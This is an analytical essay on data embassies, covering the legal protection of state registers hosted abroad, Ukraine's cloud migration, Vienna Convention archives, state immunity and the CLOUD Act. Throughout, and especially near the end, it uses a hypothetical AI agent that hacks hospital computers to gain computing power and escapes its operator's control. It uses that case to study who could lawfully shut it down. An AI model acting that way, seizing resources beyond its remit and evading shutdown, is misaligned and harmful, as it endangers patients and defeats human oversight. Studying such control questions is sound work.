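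Amazon's best-known figure, over 10 petabytes (10 million gigabytes), is the least informative about registers because it includes data from universities, a large online school and dozens of companies. One bank, PrivatBank, moved 4 petabytes. If Amazon included the bank in the total, as its account suggests, roughly 6 petabytes remain for everyone else. The total also stayed at about 10 petabytes while the number of state migrations rose from 61 to 100, so it can only be rough.

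By 2025, the digital ministry was using the same number, 10 million gigabytes, for the storage space that Ukraine had received for backup copies of state registers, according to dev.ua's *Foreign providers have provided state registries with access to the cloud*. Amazon had used it for the amount of data that customers had already moved.

### Microsoft, Google and the Polish government

AWS was one of several hosts. The ministry also lists Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Google Cloud among the foreign services that helped, but it does not say which company hosts which registers. President Zelenskyy gave Microsoft and Google the same peace prize as Amazon. Microsoft's role seems likely to grow, since it has signed a memorandum with the ministry on cloud systems and AI infrastructure, according to Ukrinform's *From AI to cloud technologies*. None of this shows whether a particular register is in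 a building that also runs AI.

Poland is the exception to Ukraine's use of commercial providers. The ministry credits "colleagues from the Polish government", naming Janusz Cieszyński, with setting up separate infrastructure for Ukraine's tax register. As in Luxembourg, another state provided the hosting, but the ministry mentions no treaty that would make the servers inviolable. Polish officials would probably still hesitate, for political reasons, to switch off a system that their own government had set up for Ukraine.

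### What runs abroad and what is only a copy

The clearest public example is Diia, the app and website through which Ukrainians use government services and show digital documents. Diia relies on data centers of several providers in different places, and it copies its data and applications to AWS every day. If strikes or power cuts disable the main sites, it can operate fully on AWS "for 2 days", according to the English version of dev.ua's report. The ministry may have meant "within" two days, in which case the service could take up to two days to start but could then continue. Under either reading, the AWS copy is normally a backup and would become a live service in an emergency.

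Less information is available about other systems. *Концепція розвитку хмарних послуг в Україні на період 2026–2031 років*, a draft strategy for government cloud services from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, includes results from a December 2025 survey of public bodies. Backups and archives were in the cloud in 39 percent of cases, and registers and databases in 35 percent. The published results do not separate foreign clouds from Ukrainian ones, so they don't show how many registers run abroad.

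Russian strikes on Kyiv's data centers in autumn 2026 suggest that important services still depended on servers in Ukraine. Melnyk (2026), in *Які ризики має перенесення держсервісів за кордон через атаки РФ на дата-центри*, reports that government services and document processing stopped. The Parkovyi data center permanently closed its Kyiv site after attacks on 1 October. Two other operators stopped work because of heavy damage, according to ForUA's *Україна розглядає можливість розміщення державного дата-центру за кордоном*. Copies abroad may well have saved data, but they did not keep every service running.

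After a cyberattack in December 2024, the Justice Ministry suspended its registers, which notaries and officials need for property sales and other everyday business. The government blamed Russia. Full recovery took until January. XakNet, a pro-Russian hacking group, claimed to have deleted the main databases and backups on servers in Poland. Ukraine did not publicly confirm the claim about Poland, and hackers have reason to exaggerate. The recovery suggests that usable copies survived, but it does not show whether they were abroad.

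Even so, the claim describes something that could happen. Distance protects a copy from missiles but not from an intruder who has stolen an administrator's password that works on both the original and the backup. Resolution 1500 partly addresses this by requiring encrypted copies on separate physical media. Once the media are unplugged, nobody can delete those copies over a network.

### Contracts in place of a treaty

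No host state appears to have given Ukraine treaty protection for the data it moved in 2022. Vitalii Balashov, a deputy digital minister, said in October 2026 that Ukraine was considering a data center abroad with a status similar to a diplomatic one, but had not agreed to any of the options. The ministry was in talks with Luxembourg and other countries. Bagnet's *Мінцифри презентує нову концепцію зберігання держданих із резервуванням у закордонних хмарах* reports that in November the ministry said the project was under way but confirmed that it had not chosen a country or a model.

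Ukraine probably does not yet have such protection for its existing sites, since the ministry presents Estonia's arrangement as something to work towards. A secret agreement is possible, but it would do little to stop a police force or a foreign military that did not know about it.

Protection for the data in commercial clouds therefore depends on contracts, the host state's ordinary law, and whatever general international law adds. Any encrypted drives in Ukrainian embassies are better protected because the Vienna Convention protects the embassy buildings.

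Under Resolution 1500, a contract with a foreign cloud company must cover Ukraine's access to its data, continuity of service, notice of cyber incidents, the return and deletion of data, *force majeure*, and disputes. These terms bind the company, but they give Ukraine no promise from the host state. If the host state orders the company to cut the power, Ukraine might have a claim for compensation, or no claim if the contract treats government orders as *force majeure*.

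The cloud law also requires contracts with public bodies to be subject to Ukrainian law and courts. Resolution 1500's list of terms for foreign contracts omits this requirement. Even where the requirement applies, a Ukrainian judgment can't stop foreign officials from acting under their own country's law. SUD.UA's *Cloud services and data centers await new operating rules* reports that parliament is considering a bill that would drop the government's standard cloud contract and give the parties more freedom over terms.

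The speed of the move explains why Ukraine had no treaty in 2022, but not why it still has none in 2026. Part of the reason may be that Ukraine at first treated foreign hosting as temporary. The March 2022 law requires public bodies to bring their systems, backups and registers home within six months after martial law ends. In February 2025 the government adopted a resolution that lets data stay abroad after the war, and the ministry now describes a mix of Ukrainian and foreign clouds as a long-term design. However, a government resolution cannot normally override an act of parliament, and the six-month deadline was still in the law in November 2023. Unless parliament has since changed it, the resolution may allow some registers to stay abroad while the law requires their return.

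Dependence on foreign companies also has critics in Ukraine, including local cloud providers, who would gain from keeping the data at home. Tetiana Khabibrakhmanova, who heads an alliance for digital sovereignty, accepts that Ukraine needs backups abroad but opposes moving critical systems there completely. She told Melnyk that the state could lose control over who has access to its data, and over how quickly it could restore a service if a provider cut it off. The ministry's answer is to spread systems across several providers and keep a copy of everything in Ukraine. This would help if one foreign site went offline, but the ministry has not yet published a technical standard for moving data between clouds.

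The draft strategy proposes two forms of data embassy. One is a data center on the premises of a Ukrainian diplomatic mission, which the draft wrongly describes as sovereign Ukrainian territory. The other is rented space in a partner country, where an agreement would give the rooms and equipment protection equivalent to diplomatic inviolability. The draft also proposes that Ukrainian law govern the information stored there. Balashov has said that Ukrainian law would not apply on the site. This is compatible with the draft if the agreement distinguishes between the data and the building.

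These protected sites would hold backups of the most critical information, while the originals would stay in hardened data centers in Ukraine. Ukraine would also keep using public clouds, including for backups abroad. So even if Luxembourg or another country signs an agreement, some of Ukraine's state data will probably stay in commercial data centers that the agreement does not cover.

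## How the law protects state data when no treaty covers it

A guest state with registers on a cloud company's servers has to look for protection in general international law, which by default favours the host state. According to the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, states have sovereign authority over computer infrastructure on their territory, subject to their international obligations (quoted in Krishnamurthy, *Anchoring Digital Sovereignty*). A host state may therefore switch off a data center unless the guest state can point to an obligation that forbids it.

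Security engineers distinguish confidentiality, which means that outsiders can't read the data, from availability, which means that its users can reach it. Copying a disk breaches confidentiality, while cutting the power takes away availability without revealing any data. A rule that protects only confidentiality therefore doesn't prohibit cutting the power.

### Embassy buildings and embassy files

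Almost every state has joined the Vienna Convention, as Denza notes in *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*, and its main rules are also widely regarded as binding custom. Article 22 makes the premises of a diplomatic mission inviolable. These premises include buildings or parts of buildings used for the mission's purposes, whoever owns them (Centre for International Law, *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*, 1961).

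The hall can therefore count as embassy premises even though a cloud company owns it. The difficulty, as with Estonia's server room, is that G's embassy in H does no work there. A state also needs the host's express consent before it opens an office of its mission outside the town where the mission is based, and a ministry that has only rented servers in an industrial park has not asked for that consent.

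Article 24 looks more useful, because it protects the "archives and documents of the mission" at any time and "wherever they may be". Before 1961, the protection of embassy papers depended largely on that of the building or diplomatic bag they were in, and the status of papers kept elsewhere was uncertain. The conference that adopted the Convention added "wherever they may be" to settle this. Denza writes in *Inviolability of the Archives* that it added "at any time" so that the protection would continue if the two states broke off relations or went to war.

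Archives can be electronic and can be held outside the embassy, but they have to belong to the mission. A land register normally belongs to a ministry, so it usually would not qualify.

The leading judgment on this point is the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Bancoult No 3)* (2018). Olivier Bancoult represented people whom Britain had removed from the Chagos Islands in the early 1970s. He challenged Britain's no-fishing marine reserve around the islands, arguing that its real purpose was to prevent the islanders' return. His main evidence was a May 2009 cable in which the US embassy in London reported on a meeting with British officials. WikiLeaks had obtained the cable, and two newspapers had published it. The British government objected that the cable was part of the embassy's inviolable archives, so no British court could use it.

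Bancoult lost the case on other grounds, but the judges unanimously held that the court could use the cable. One reason was that the cable was already public. Lord Mance's other reason matters more for registers. The embassy had sent the cable to the State Department in Washington and to other offices, and the leaked copy had probably come from one of them. The State Department's copy was in the custody of the US federal government and was not part of the London embassy's archive. Two copies of the same text can therefore have different legal status, depending on which office holds them.

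Under Lord Sumption's test, a document belongs to the mission if the mission's staff control access to it, regardless of its origin or contents. Article 24 does not cover the documents of any other organ of the state.

Under this test, Article 24 almost certainly does not cover a land register in a commercial cloud. A ministry or registry office controls the register, and the embassy may not be able to open it. The embassy likely cannot open confidential data in Ukraine's backups, because Ukraine's rules allow only the register's owner and administrators to hold the keys.

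The control test also suggests a way to protect a backup. Lord Sumption accepted that Article 24 protects papers from another ministry while the mission's staff control them. G could have its embassy in H sign the contract with the cloud company and keep the only passwords and keys to the backup. H might object that this is a way around the Convention, since a mission's functions are to represent its state, protect its nationals, negotiate, report home and promote friendly relations. G could reply that protection depends on control, whatever the data contains. I expect the argument would be close. In any case, the arrangement works only for a backup, because if officials at home enter house sales in the register every day, the ministry plainly controls it.

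The judgment binds only British courts. But Lord Sumption observed that cases elsewhere on the use of embassy papers are rare, so foreign judges and ministries have few other rulings to consult.

### Embassy files on a private server

If the data does count as the mission's archive, it probably keeps its protection on a company's server. Lord Mance quoted with approval the view of Rosalyn Higgins, later president of the International Court of Justice, that the phrase "wherever they may be" covers archives stored in a building other than the embassy. Austria took a similar position in 2024. According to the Cyber Law Toolkit, it considers a mission's electronic archives inviolable wherever they are, and remote access to computers inside an embassy unlawful without consent, even if no official enters the building.

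The Tallinn Manual's experts disagreed about private servers, but accounts of the dispute differ. *Immunity in cyberspace* (Ambassador at Large, 2026), a newsletter by the former British ambassador Antony Stokes, describes the dispute as being about how far the protection extends to archives stored outside the mission. According to the toolkit, the experts disagreed only about whether all states, or just the host state, must respect archives stored on private servers. If the toolkit is right, the host state must respect them on either view. Stokes adds that no court has yet tested diplomatic immunity in cyberspace, so a guest state could not be confident of winning.

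### Whether a power cut violates an archive

Even a protected archive may have no right to electricity. But according to Denza, the drafters of Article 24 meant "inviolable" to rule out any interference by the host state's authorities. If that is the standard, cutting the power to a server that the host state knows holds embassy archives looks like a violation. The International Court of Justice applied the accompanying duty of protection in 1980, when it held that Iran had violated Article 24, among other articles, by failing to end the militants' occupation of the US embassy in Tehran.

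H can respond with Lord Sumption's reasoning. He called inviolability a "protean word", whose meaning depends on its context and purpose, and said the purpose of Article 24 was to protect the confidentiality of the mission's work. A two-day power cut doesn't make that work less confidential. But he was deciding whether a court could use a leaked document, and the case did not involve damage to an archive. The wider reading seems right for destruction, since otherwise a host state could burn an embassy's files as long as it didn't read them. It is much harder to call a temporary outage aimed at somebody else's machines a violation.

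The Convention also requires the host to give a mission "full facilities" for its functions and to protect its official communications. An embassy that lost its email in the shutdown could complain under these articles, but they don't cover the loss of government services at home, such as the registration of house sales.

There may also be an exception for emergencies. In the 1940s a Quebec court upheld a conviction based on papers that a defector had taken from the Soviet embassy in Ottawa. One of its reasons was that a state's right of self-preservation could override the immunity of embassy documents. Lord Mance called the decision controversial, but he did not rule out an exception in "extraordinary circumstances". H might cite this if the AI system threatened H's hospitals. The precedent fits badly, though, because the Soviet embassy's staff had conspired against Canada, while G has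 only rented space in the same building as the AI operator.

### State immunity and court seizures

State immunity is more promising for a ministry's register because it does not depend on an embassy. Courts normally may not seize or freeze property that a foreign state uses for government purposes, even to pay a debt the state admits it owes. The main text is the convention on jurisdictional immunities that the United Nations (2004) adopted. Article 21 lists kinds of state property that courts must not treat as commercial, including the state's archives, unless they are for sale. A creditor can therefore have these archives seized only if the state has agreed or has set them aside to satisfy the claim.

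If G stopped paying its cloud bill, the company could probably sue G for the money, because most countries no longer give states immunity for commercial acts. Even if the company won, it could not have the land register seized and sold. A live register may not be an "archive" in the ordinary sense, but the convention protects it as property in government use.

The convention is not in force because it needs thirty ratifications, and the United Nations still lists it as short of that number. *United Nations Convention on Jurisdictional Immunities of States and Their Property*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, lists ratifications by Austria, France and Finland, among others, but none by Estonia, which signed in 2006. A guest state could still argue that Article 21 reflects customary law. The preamble supports this argument by describing state immunity in general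 as an accepted principle of customary law, but it does not prove that each article reflects custom.

For a shutdown, the convention's wording is a bigger problem than its status. Its part on seizures covers measures "in connection with proceedings before a court". If H's energy ministry orders the utility to disconnect the building, the register goes offline, but there are no court proceedings and nobody is taking G's property to satisfy a claim.

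G would have a somewhat better argument if H asked a court to order the cloud company to disconnect the site. Under Article 6, a case can count as being against a foreign state, even if that state is not a party, when it in effect seeks to affect the state's property, rights or activities. H would answer that it wants to stop the AI system and that the effect on G's registers is incidental.

The General Assembly also recorded its understanding that the convention does not cover criminal proceedings. This is a serious gap, because police are likely to open a criminal investigation into an AI system that breaks into hospitals. If they seized servers under a warrant, G would have to rely on whatever immunity customary law gives.

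Ownership is another difficulty. Unlike Estonia's servers in Luxembourg, servers in a public cloud belong to the cloud company, so G could claim protection only for its data on them. G would then have to argue that switching off the company's machines is a measure against G's property.

State immunity can also work against the guest state. If G sued H or A in G's own courts for the loss of its registers, the defendant could plead immunity. Ambassador at Large reports that the UK Supreme Court narrowed this defence in July 2026 in a case about spyware. Two Bahraini activists in London alleged that Bahrain's agents had infected their laptops. Bahrain argued that it was immune because its agents had been abroad. The judges held by three to two that hacking a computer in Britain from abroad is an act in Britain, so the activists could sue for personal injury. This reasoning would not help G much,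 since its servers are in H and a lost land register is not a personal injury.

### The papers Australia took from a lawyer's office

A guest state could make the bolder claim that official papers are inviolable simply because they belong to a sovereign state. Timor-Leste made this claim against Australia at the International Court of Justice in *Questions relating to the Seizure and Detention of Certain Documents and Data* (2014).

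On 3 December 2013, Australian agents with a warrant took documents and electronic data from the Canberra office of a lawyer who advised Timor-Leste. Some of the material concerned an arbitration between the two countries under a treaty on the Timor Sea. This case resembles a government cloud more closely than Bancoult's does, because a state had left its data with a private firm in another country and that country's authorities seized it.

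Timor-Leste claimed that it owned the material and that, because it was a sovereign state, the material was inviolable and immune. Australia replied that international law has no general principle making state papers immune or inviolable. A ruling would have been useful to any state that keeps records in a foreign cloud.

The Court did not rule on Timor-Leste's wider claim about state papers. Timor-Leste had asked for provisional measures, which are temporary orders to protect a party's rights until judgment, so the Court had to decide only whether the claimed rights were plausible. It found that "at least some" of them were, and named the right to conduct an arbitration or negotiations without interference and the right to communicate confidentially with legal advisers. It based these on the equality of sovereign states, since one party to a dispute should not be able to read the other's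 legal advice.

This reasoning would be hard to extend to a land register. A guest state could use the order to protect its lawyers' files if they were on the same servers. For its other data, it could argue only that the Court had left the question open.

Timor-Leste had asked Australia to hand the material over to the Court. According to the American Society of International Law, the Court instead told Australia to keep it under seal and to ensure that nobody used it to Timor-Leste's disadvantage before the case ended. This protected the secrets in the papers but did not let Timor-Leste use them. A similar order would do very little for a state whose only copy of its population register was on the seized disks.

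The Court had planned to hear the full case in September 2014 but adjourned the hearings so the two countries could seek a settlement, as LSJ's *Timor-Leste v Australia* reports. Australia returned the material in 2015, and the case ended without a judgment.

The case does show how quickly the Court can act. Timor-Leste filed its request on 17 December 2013. The next day the Court's president called on Australia to do nothing that might prejudice the rights Timor-Leste claimed, and the Court issued its order eleven weeks later. Even a letter sent that quickly would come too late to stop H from cutting the power within hours, but it might deter H from wiping the disks afterward. To get an order, G would have to show a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm, which would be much easier if the data center held the only surviving copy than if it held a backup. The Court could take the case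 only because both countries had accepted its jurisdiction in advance, which many states have not done.

### The contract and the company's home government

Unlike the rules above, a cloud contract can explicitly promise availability, but like Ukraine's contracts, it binds only the company. The parties can't solve this by choosing a favourable law to govern the contract, because such a choice cannot set aside a state's public law, as Yeong notes in *Understanding Data Embassies and Corridors*.

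When a state stores data in a commercial cloud, the government of the company's home country can also have legal power over that data. The large foreign cloud companies that have helped Ukraine are all American. The best-known law that applies to such companies is the US CLOUD Act of March 2018. It requires a company under US jurisdiction that receives a valid order to preserve or disclose data in its "possession, custody or control", even if the data is stored abroad.

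A state normally may not enforce its law on another state's territory, for example by sending agents to seize evidence. Under the CLOUD Act, US authorities do not need to send agents, because they can order a company to retrieve the data. Krishnamurthy notes that lawyers are still debating whether remote access to data counts as forbidden enforcement abroad.

The company can ask a US court to change or cancel some orders if disclosure might break the law of a "qualifying" foreign government, meaning one with an agreement with the United States under the act. The court weighs both governments' interests, the importance of the evidence, the company's links to the United States and whether a less damaging alternative exists. The company cannot hand over readable data if only the guest state has the keys, as with Ukraine's encrypted backups.

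This law is now the subject of a diplomatic dispute. On 23 November 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent a cable giving US diplomats until 19 December to challenge foreign objections to the law. The State Department has not published the cable, and accounts of it rely on Reuters, which reviewed a copy. According to EconoTimes' *Rubio Memo Tells Diplomats To Challenge Foreign CLOUD Act Objections* (2026), Rubio wrote that the law "should not be conflated with China's data access rules".

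The cable lists three sources of concern. One is SecNumCloud, a French certification for cloud services with safeguards against legal demands from outside the European Union. The others are debates in Malaysia and the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which would set criteria for how independent a cloud service is from foreign control. The European Commission published that proposal in June 2026, and EU governments aim to adopt it in late 2027. Money is at stake as well as privacy. International Business Times' *The U.S.'s Reach Into Foreign Data is Facing Pushback* (2026) reports that such rules could keep American companies out of government contracts.

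Most of this argument is about reading data. A CLOUD Act order requires a company to copy or preserve a register, which can keep running in the meantime. The act lets US authorities obtain evidence about a dangerous AI system from an American cloud company, but it doesn't let them switch the system off.

Another dispute from 2026 is more relevant to a shutdown. After the US government's order of 12 June led Anthropic to withdraw two AI models worldwide, Christophe Grudler, a French member of the European Parliament, said the United States held "a real 'kill-switch'" over essential technologies. In July, Rubio sent diplomats a cable with talking points against this description. The cable said there was "no government 'magic button'" and that pausing narrow uses of a technology was not a kill switch, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back*.

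The order lasted only weeks and concerned access to AI models, so it is weak evidence that Washington would cut off a foreign government's access to its stored records. But it shows that an order from a company's home government can end a service in every country at once, without anyone entering a data center. Encryption doesn't prevent this. The French certification protects against demands for data, but that doesn't keep the service running unless the certification also prevents a foreign parent company from stopping it.

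### Switching off first and reading later

The rules on confidentiality become important after the machines are off, because investigators will copy disks to find out what the AI system did. In a public cloud, storage that held the AI operator's files may also hold parts of G's population register. G could then ask for an order like the one Timor-Leste obtained, sealing the material and banning its use, although the Court has so far found such a claim plausible only for legal communications.

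During the shutdown, G needs a rule that protects the availability of its data, and general international law offers very little. The most relevant official statement is Austria's view that a cyber operation that destroys government data in a data embassy may violate the guest state's sovereignty as well as the host's. That view concerns destruction rather than an outage, and a special agreement usually covers data embassies anyway. Article 24 might forbid a power cut if G's embassy controlled the data and a court read "interference" broadly. An ordinary register under a ministry's control has neither protection. If H cuts the building's power for two days and leaves the disks alone, it probably breaches none of these rules, and G's main claim is for compensation from the cloud company, if the contract allows it.

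## Later agreements and laws, and protected sites that run AI

A guest state that wants more protection than general international law provides must get it from the host, through either an agreement or a law covering foreign customers. Yeong distinguishes a "security model", which aims to keep a government's backup safe, from a "developmental model". Luxembourg's agreements with Estonia and Monaco follow the security model. Bahrain and Saudi Arabia have adopted the developmental model, mainly to attract investment in data centers.

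### Monaco and the Red Cross

Monaco signed its agreement with Luxembourg on 15 July 2021. The bill submitted to the Chambre des Députés would make the site and its data inviolable, with privileges similar to those of diplomatic missions. It also states, as the Estonian papers did, that the data center is not legally an embassy.

Monaco's site in Bissen holds what the Luxembourg government calls a digital twin of Monaco's sovereign cloud. A twin copies the systems as well as the records, so it could presumably take over if the servers in Monaco failed.

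Monaco's parliament has also passed a law that lets its authorities prosecute anyone who attacks the site, wherever the attacker is, according to Monaco Voice's *Monaco fortifies digital security with Luxembourg data center partnership*. In principle, Monaco could charge an official of an acting state who disabled the servers remotely. The official would probably claim immunity, though, and a prosecution would not restore the servers.

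The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which helps victims of armed conflict, is not a state, but more than 110 countries grant it privileges like those of an international organisation. Its agreement with Luxembourg, in force since September 2023, has stronger wording than Estonia's on several points that matter for a shutdown. Raab-Gray and Marelli, who both work at the ICRC, explain the agreement from its side in *Inviolability in the digital era* (2025).

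Unlike Estonia's treaty, the agreement covers commercial sites. A protected data center can be part of a facility that Luxembourg provides, or space that the ICRC rents directly from a local company.

It also forbids more than Estonia's treaty does. Luxembourg must not interfere with the ICRC's archives by official measures or "any other action, including by cyber means". The archives include data, software and equipment, including the units that distribute power to the racks. If Luxembourg cut the electricity, the ICRC could rely on the words "any other action", whereas Estonia would have to argue that "inviolable" covers more than the four acts its treaty lists. Raab-Gray and Marelli include disrupting data among the forbidden forms of remote interference, but they do not discuss power cuts.

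The rule on entry, including the presumed approval in emergencies, is the same as Estonia's. Raab-Gray and Marelli, two ICRC employees, justify the exception by saying that a fire could destroy servers that hold many people's data, and ICRC staff may not be there to deal with it. This supports the narrower reading, in which only physical dangers to the site count as emergencies, though they do not speak for both parties.

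Protection is weaker on shared cloud servers. Raab-Gray and Marelli think that servers could count as an organisation's premises only if they are dedicated to that organisation. Its data on shared servers would still be part of its archives, provided it can access, change, delete or transfer the data, even if it does not have exclusive control. On this view, police could enter a commercial data hall that holds ICRC data on shared machines, but they could not lawfully interfere with the data.

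Ukraine, which is in talks with Luxembourg about a protected site, would probably gain more from this text than from Estonia's, because it already depends on commercial providers. But Luxembourg may be less generous to a state than to an international organisation, because a state can keep some of its servers at home, while an international organisation has no territory and has to rely on its hosts.

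### Bahrain's law for cloud customers

Bahrain passed a general law in 2018 instead of making a separate agreement with each guest. *Data embassies* (Nighat, 2026) describes Bahrain as the only country to have enacted a data-embassy law. Under *Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018* (Legislation & Legal Opinion Commission, 2018), content that a foreign customer, whether a company or a government, stores in a designated data center falls under the exclusive jurisdiction of the customer's home state. Bahrain's cabinet decides which countries and data centers qualify.

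Suppose a court in guest state G orders a cloud company in Bahrain to preserve G's land register. The company must send Bahrain's attorney general a copy of the order. If the order is final and can no longer be appealed, the attorney general or a Bahraini judge must have it enforced at G's request.

The decree does not make the data center inviolable. It has no rule on who may enter, and so no exception for emergencies. Bahraini police and energy officials seem to keep their ordinary powers over the building, even though another state has jurisdiction over the data stored there.

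This division could make it legally harder to stop a single AI agent than to cut power to the whole building, even though stopping only the agent would spare G's registers. The decree's definition of customer content includes software, computational results and machine images, which are files from which a cloud company can start a virtual machine. It therefore covers an AI agent that a foreign firm runs in a designated center. If a Bahraini court ordered the cloud company to suspend or delete the agent, the firm could object that only its home state may give orders about it. The firm would have a weaker objection to a power cut, because that order would be about the building.

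Bahrain could get around this by asking the firm's home state to issue the order, or the cloud company could suspend the account under its own contract. But Yeong points out that a foreign state may not know that its law applies, may not have agreed to enforce it, or may be unable to investigate from a distance. Yeong was writing about data breaches, but with an AI agent, each government could wait for the other to act while the agent keeps running.

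Bahrain's cabinet can also remove a country or a data center from the list. Removal would not help in an emergency, because the law continues to apply for 120 days afterward.

### Saudi Arabia's three hubs

On 14 April 2025, Saudi Arabia's communications regulator, CST (2025), opened a one-month consultation on a draft Global AI Hub Law. The draft is meant for both governments and AI companies, and would create three kinds of site.

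A guest country would run a *private hub* under its own law, by agreement with Saudi Arabia. Bird & Bird's *KSA* (2025) describes these sites as having sovereign immunity. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) says a hub can be a physically isolated part of a data center.

In an *extended hub*, a company would host data and services under the guest country's law. Pinsent Masons reports that the guest government would have to guarantee that the company complies with the rules. In a *virtual hub*, which resembles the Bahraini model, a commercial provider would host foreign customers' content, including software and applications, under the law of the customers' home state.

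According to *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025), a summary of the articles by the law firm Al Tamimi & Company, private hubs' operations must follow international law and must not compromise Saudi infrastructure. Local authorities may also "intervene during emergencies". If the final law uses a word as broad as "intervene", it would allow more than the Luxembourg agreements, which presume approval only for entry. The same rules apply to extended hubs unless the parties agree otherwise, so a guest country with enough bargaining power might negotiate the emergency clause away.

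Saudi Arabia could also end an arrangement. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* lists safety, national security and sovereignty as grounds for doing so. The privileges would again continue for 120 days for a virtual hub, and for the period set in the agreement for the other two types of hub.

The proposal apparently had not become law by late August 2026, when Nighat still called it a draft. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* also describes it as not enacted. No guest state can rely on it yet, and its terms may change.

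| Text | What it protects | Entry and emergencies | Commercial sites | Live services and AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia–Luxembourg, 2017 | Room, equipment, data and systems | Officials need approval, presumed in emergencies | Only if the Luxembourg state provides the space | Covers software in general |
| Bahrain, 2018 | Home state's jurisdiction over content | No special rule | Yes, if designated | Covers software and computational results |
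| ICRC–Luxembourg, 2022 | Data center space, equipment, data and systems | As for Estonia | Yes | Covers software in general |
| Saudi draft, private and extended hubs, 2025 | Dedicated site under the guest country's law | Local authorities may intervene in emergencies | Yes, in extended hubs | Covers applications and services |
| Saudi draft, virtual hubs, 2025 | Home state's jurisdiction over content | No emergency rule in Al Tamimi & Company's summary | Yes | Covers software and applications |

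### From stored records to computing power

None of these texts limits a guest government to storing copies of its data. The Tony Blair Institute's four tiers, from backup to AI computing abroad, carry different risks.

For a tier 1 backup, such as Estonia's first copies, the main risks are corrupted files and lost access. Monaco's twin seems designed for tier 2, in which the state restarts its systems abroad.

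In tier 3, the servers may keep running even if the ministries at home cannot function. Someone still needs the legal authority to issue a passport or register a birth, and citizens need a way to reach that person. In tier 4, the use of foreign computing power or AI, the main worries are dependence on the provider, export controls and being unable to move elsewhere.

The institute regards only the first tier as relatively well established. It warns that a host state's legal guarantees may not be enough for the fourth tier, because the guest also depends on technology companies and on governments that can impose embargoes. The tiers can overlap, so a guest state might keep its population register and run a large AI system in the same protected hall.

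Governments and companies have recently shown the most interest in that fourth tier. ANI's *India, UAE to explore possibility of establishing 'Digital Embassies'* (2026) reports that on 19 January 2026 the two countries agreed to explore digital embassies under "mutually recognised sovereignty arrangements". That phrase could mean anything from treaty inviolability to a Bahraini-style choice of law. India's foreign secretary spoke of a regulatory framework for storing nationally significant data, according to New Kerala's *India, UAE to Explore 'Digital Embassies' for Sovereign Data Security* (2026). The countries' joint statement also covered AI cooperation and a supercomputing cluster in India.

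The next day at Davos, the Abu Dhabi company G42 (2026) launched a digital-embassy product for running AI. It promised governments full legal authority over their data and systems wherever the machines are. G42 is looking for customers for its very large data centers, according to Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments*. A company can't grant immunity from the police of the country it operates in, so the promise depends on the agreement the host government signs.

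At a Davos session that day, Malaysia's digital minister said guest states want such sites because limited water and energy restrict how many data centers a country can build (Digital Watch, *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI*, 2026). Singapore has been discussing a presence in GIFT City, a business district in the Indian state of Gujarat, according to Nighat.

The research firm Gartner expects at least 15 percent of countries in volatile regions to have formal data-embassy agreements by 2029, as reported by Davison (2026) in *Boom in data embassies predicted as nations combat 'digital bullseye' risk*. Only a few have them now. The Tony Blair Institute favours data embassies but considers it unclear how many governments will move critical systems abroad, and whether they will bring hosts enough business to justify the investment.

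### Dependence on cloud companies

Nighat raises a more basic objection, that data embassies may be "sovereignty washing", in which a government declares control over systems that foreign companies run. Even Estonia had help from Microsoft, Dell EMC, Ericsson and Telia. Saudi Arabia is building its data-embassy plans on deals with Nvidia, Google and Oracle. If such a company's interests diverge from those of a guest state, the state's treaty with the host government may not help much.

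Supporters acknowledge the dependence and propose ways to limit it. The Tony Blair Institute recommends that the guest state always keep control of encryption keys, user identities and access rights, and build systems it can move to another provider. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026), a framework for digital embassies written with the consultancy Bain, adds documented exit plans and regular drills in moving data and workloads.

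This reply is fairly convincing for a tier 1 backup. If G alone has the keys, the company can't read the population register, and if G has a second copy elsewhere, it can leave. The reply is weaker for a live service, since keys don't keep the servers running and a move that takes weeks won't help if the power suddenly goes off. It is weakest for a large AI system, because the guest would have to find another site with enough specialised chips. The Tony Blair Institute itself lists energy, export controls and the supply of computing power among the obstacles to moving one.

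Nighat's objection is about governments losing control of their own systems, but a cloud company's control may be useful in a shutdown. A company that can cut off a guest state's workload can also stop a dangerous AI agent in that state's protected hall, without any official entering. If the guest state holds all the administrative access, as the reply recommends, the company may be unable to stop only the agent. It could still cut the power to its own building, but that would take the registers down too.

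### When the dangerous system is in the protected hall

Suppose the invented case of G, H and A is changed so that G has a protected hall in H, under an agreement worded like Estonia's. G runs its registers there, along with an AI agent that defends its government networks. The agent starts breaking into hospital computers in state A to gain more computing power. In this version, the dangerous system belongs to the guest state and runs inside the inviolable space.

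The wording of the 2017 treaty seems to cover the agent. It classifies information systems stored in the room as archives, and an AI agent is software running on G's servers. The article that protects the population register from search and seizure would therefore also protect the agent's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The drafters presumably did not have this in mind. H could argue that a program which acts on other people's networks cannot sensibly be called an archive, but the treaty's definition gives G the stronger textual argument.

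H has a stronger argument under the treaty's purpose clause, which bans misusing the room. G would almost certainly have breached that clause if its officials ordered the attacks. The clause applies less clearly if G has lost control of the agent, because G could reply that it set up a lawful defensive system and never used the room to attack anyone.

Even a clear breach would not end the protection. Similarly, under embassy law, a host that catches an embassy spying can expel the diplomats or break off relations, but it may not search the building. These remedies make little sense for a server room with no diplomats in it. H could give notice to end the agreement, but under Estonia's treaty termination takes 24 months.

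The ICRC agreement would raise the same problem. It protects the systems the ICRC uses regardless of what each one is doing, and its ban on interference has no emergency exception. Luxembourg could argue that the protection does not cover an agent that attacks hospitals, because the ICRC's privileges exist so that it can do its humanitarian work.

Saudi Arabia's draft comes closest to covering this case. According to Al Tamimi & Company's summary, Saudi authorities could intervene in a private hub during an emergency, and the rule against compromising Saudi infrastructure would apply if the agent attacked Saudi networks. It is less clear what would happen if all the victims were in A. Saudi Arabia could call that an emergency, but it might not want to, because entering a guest country's hub at a third country's request could make it hard to attract other guest countries.

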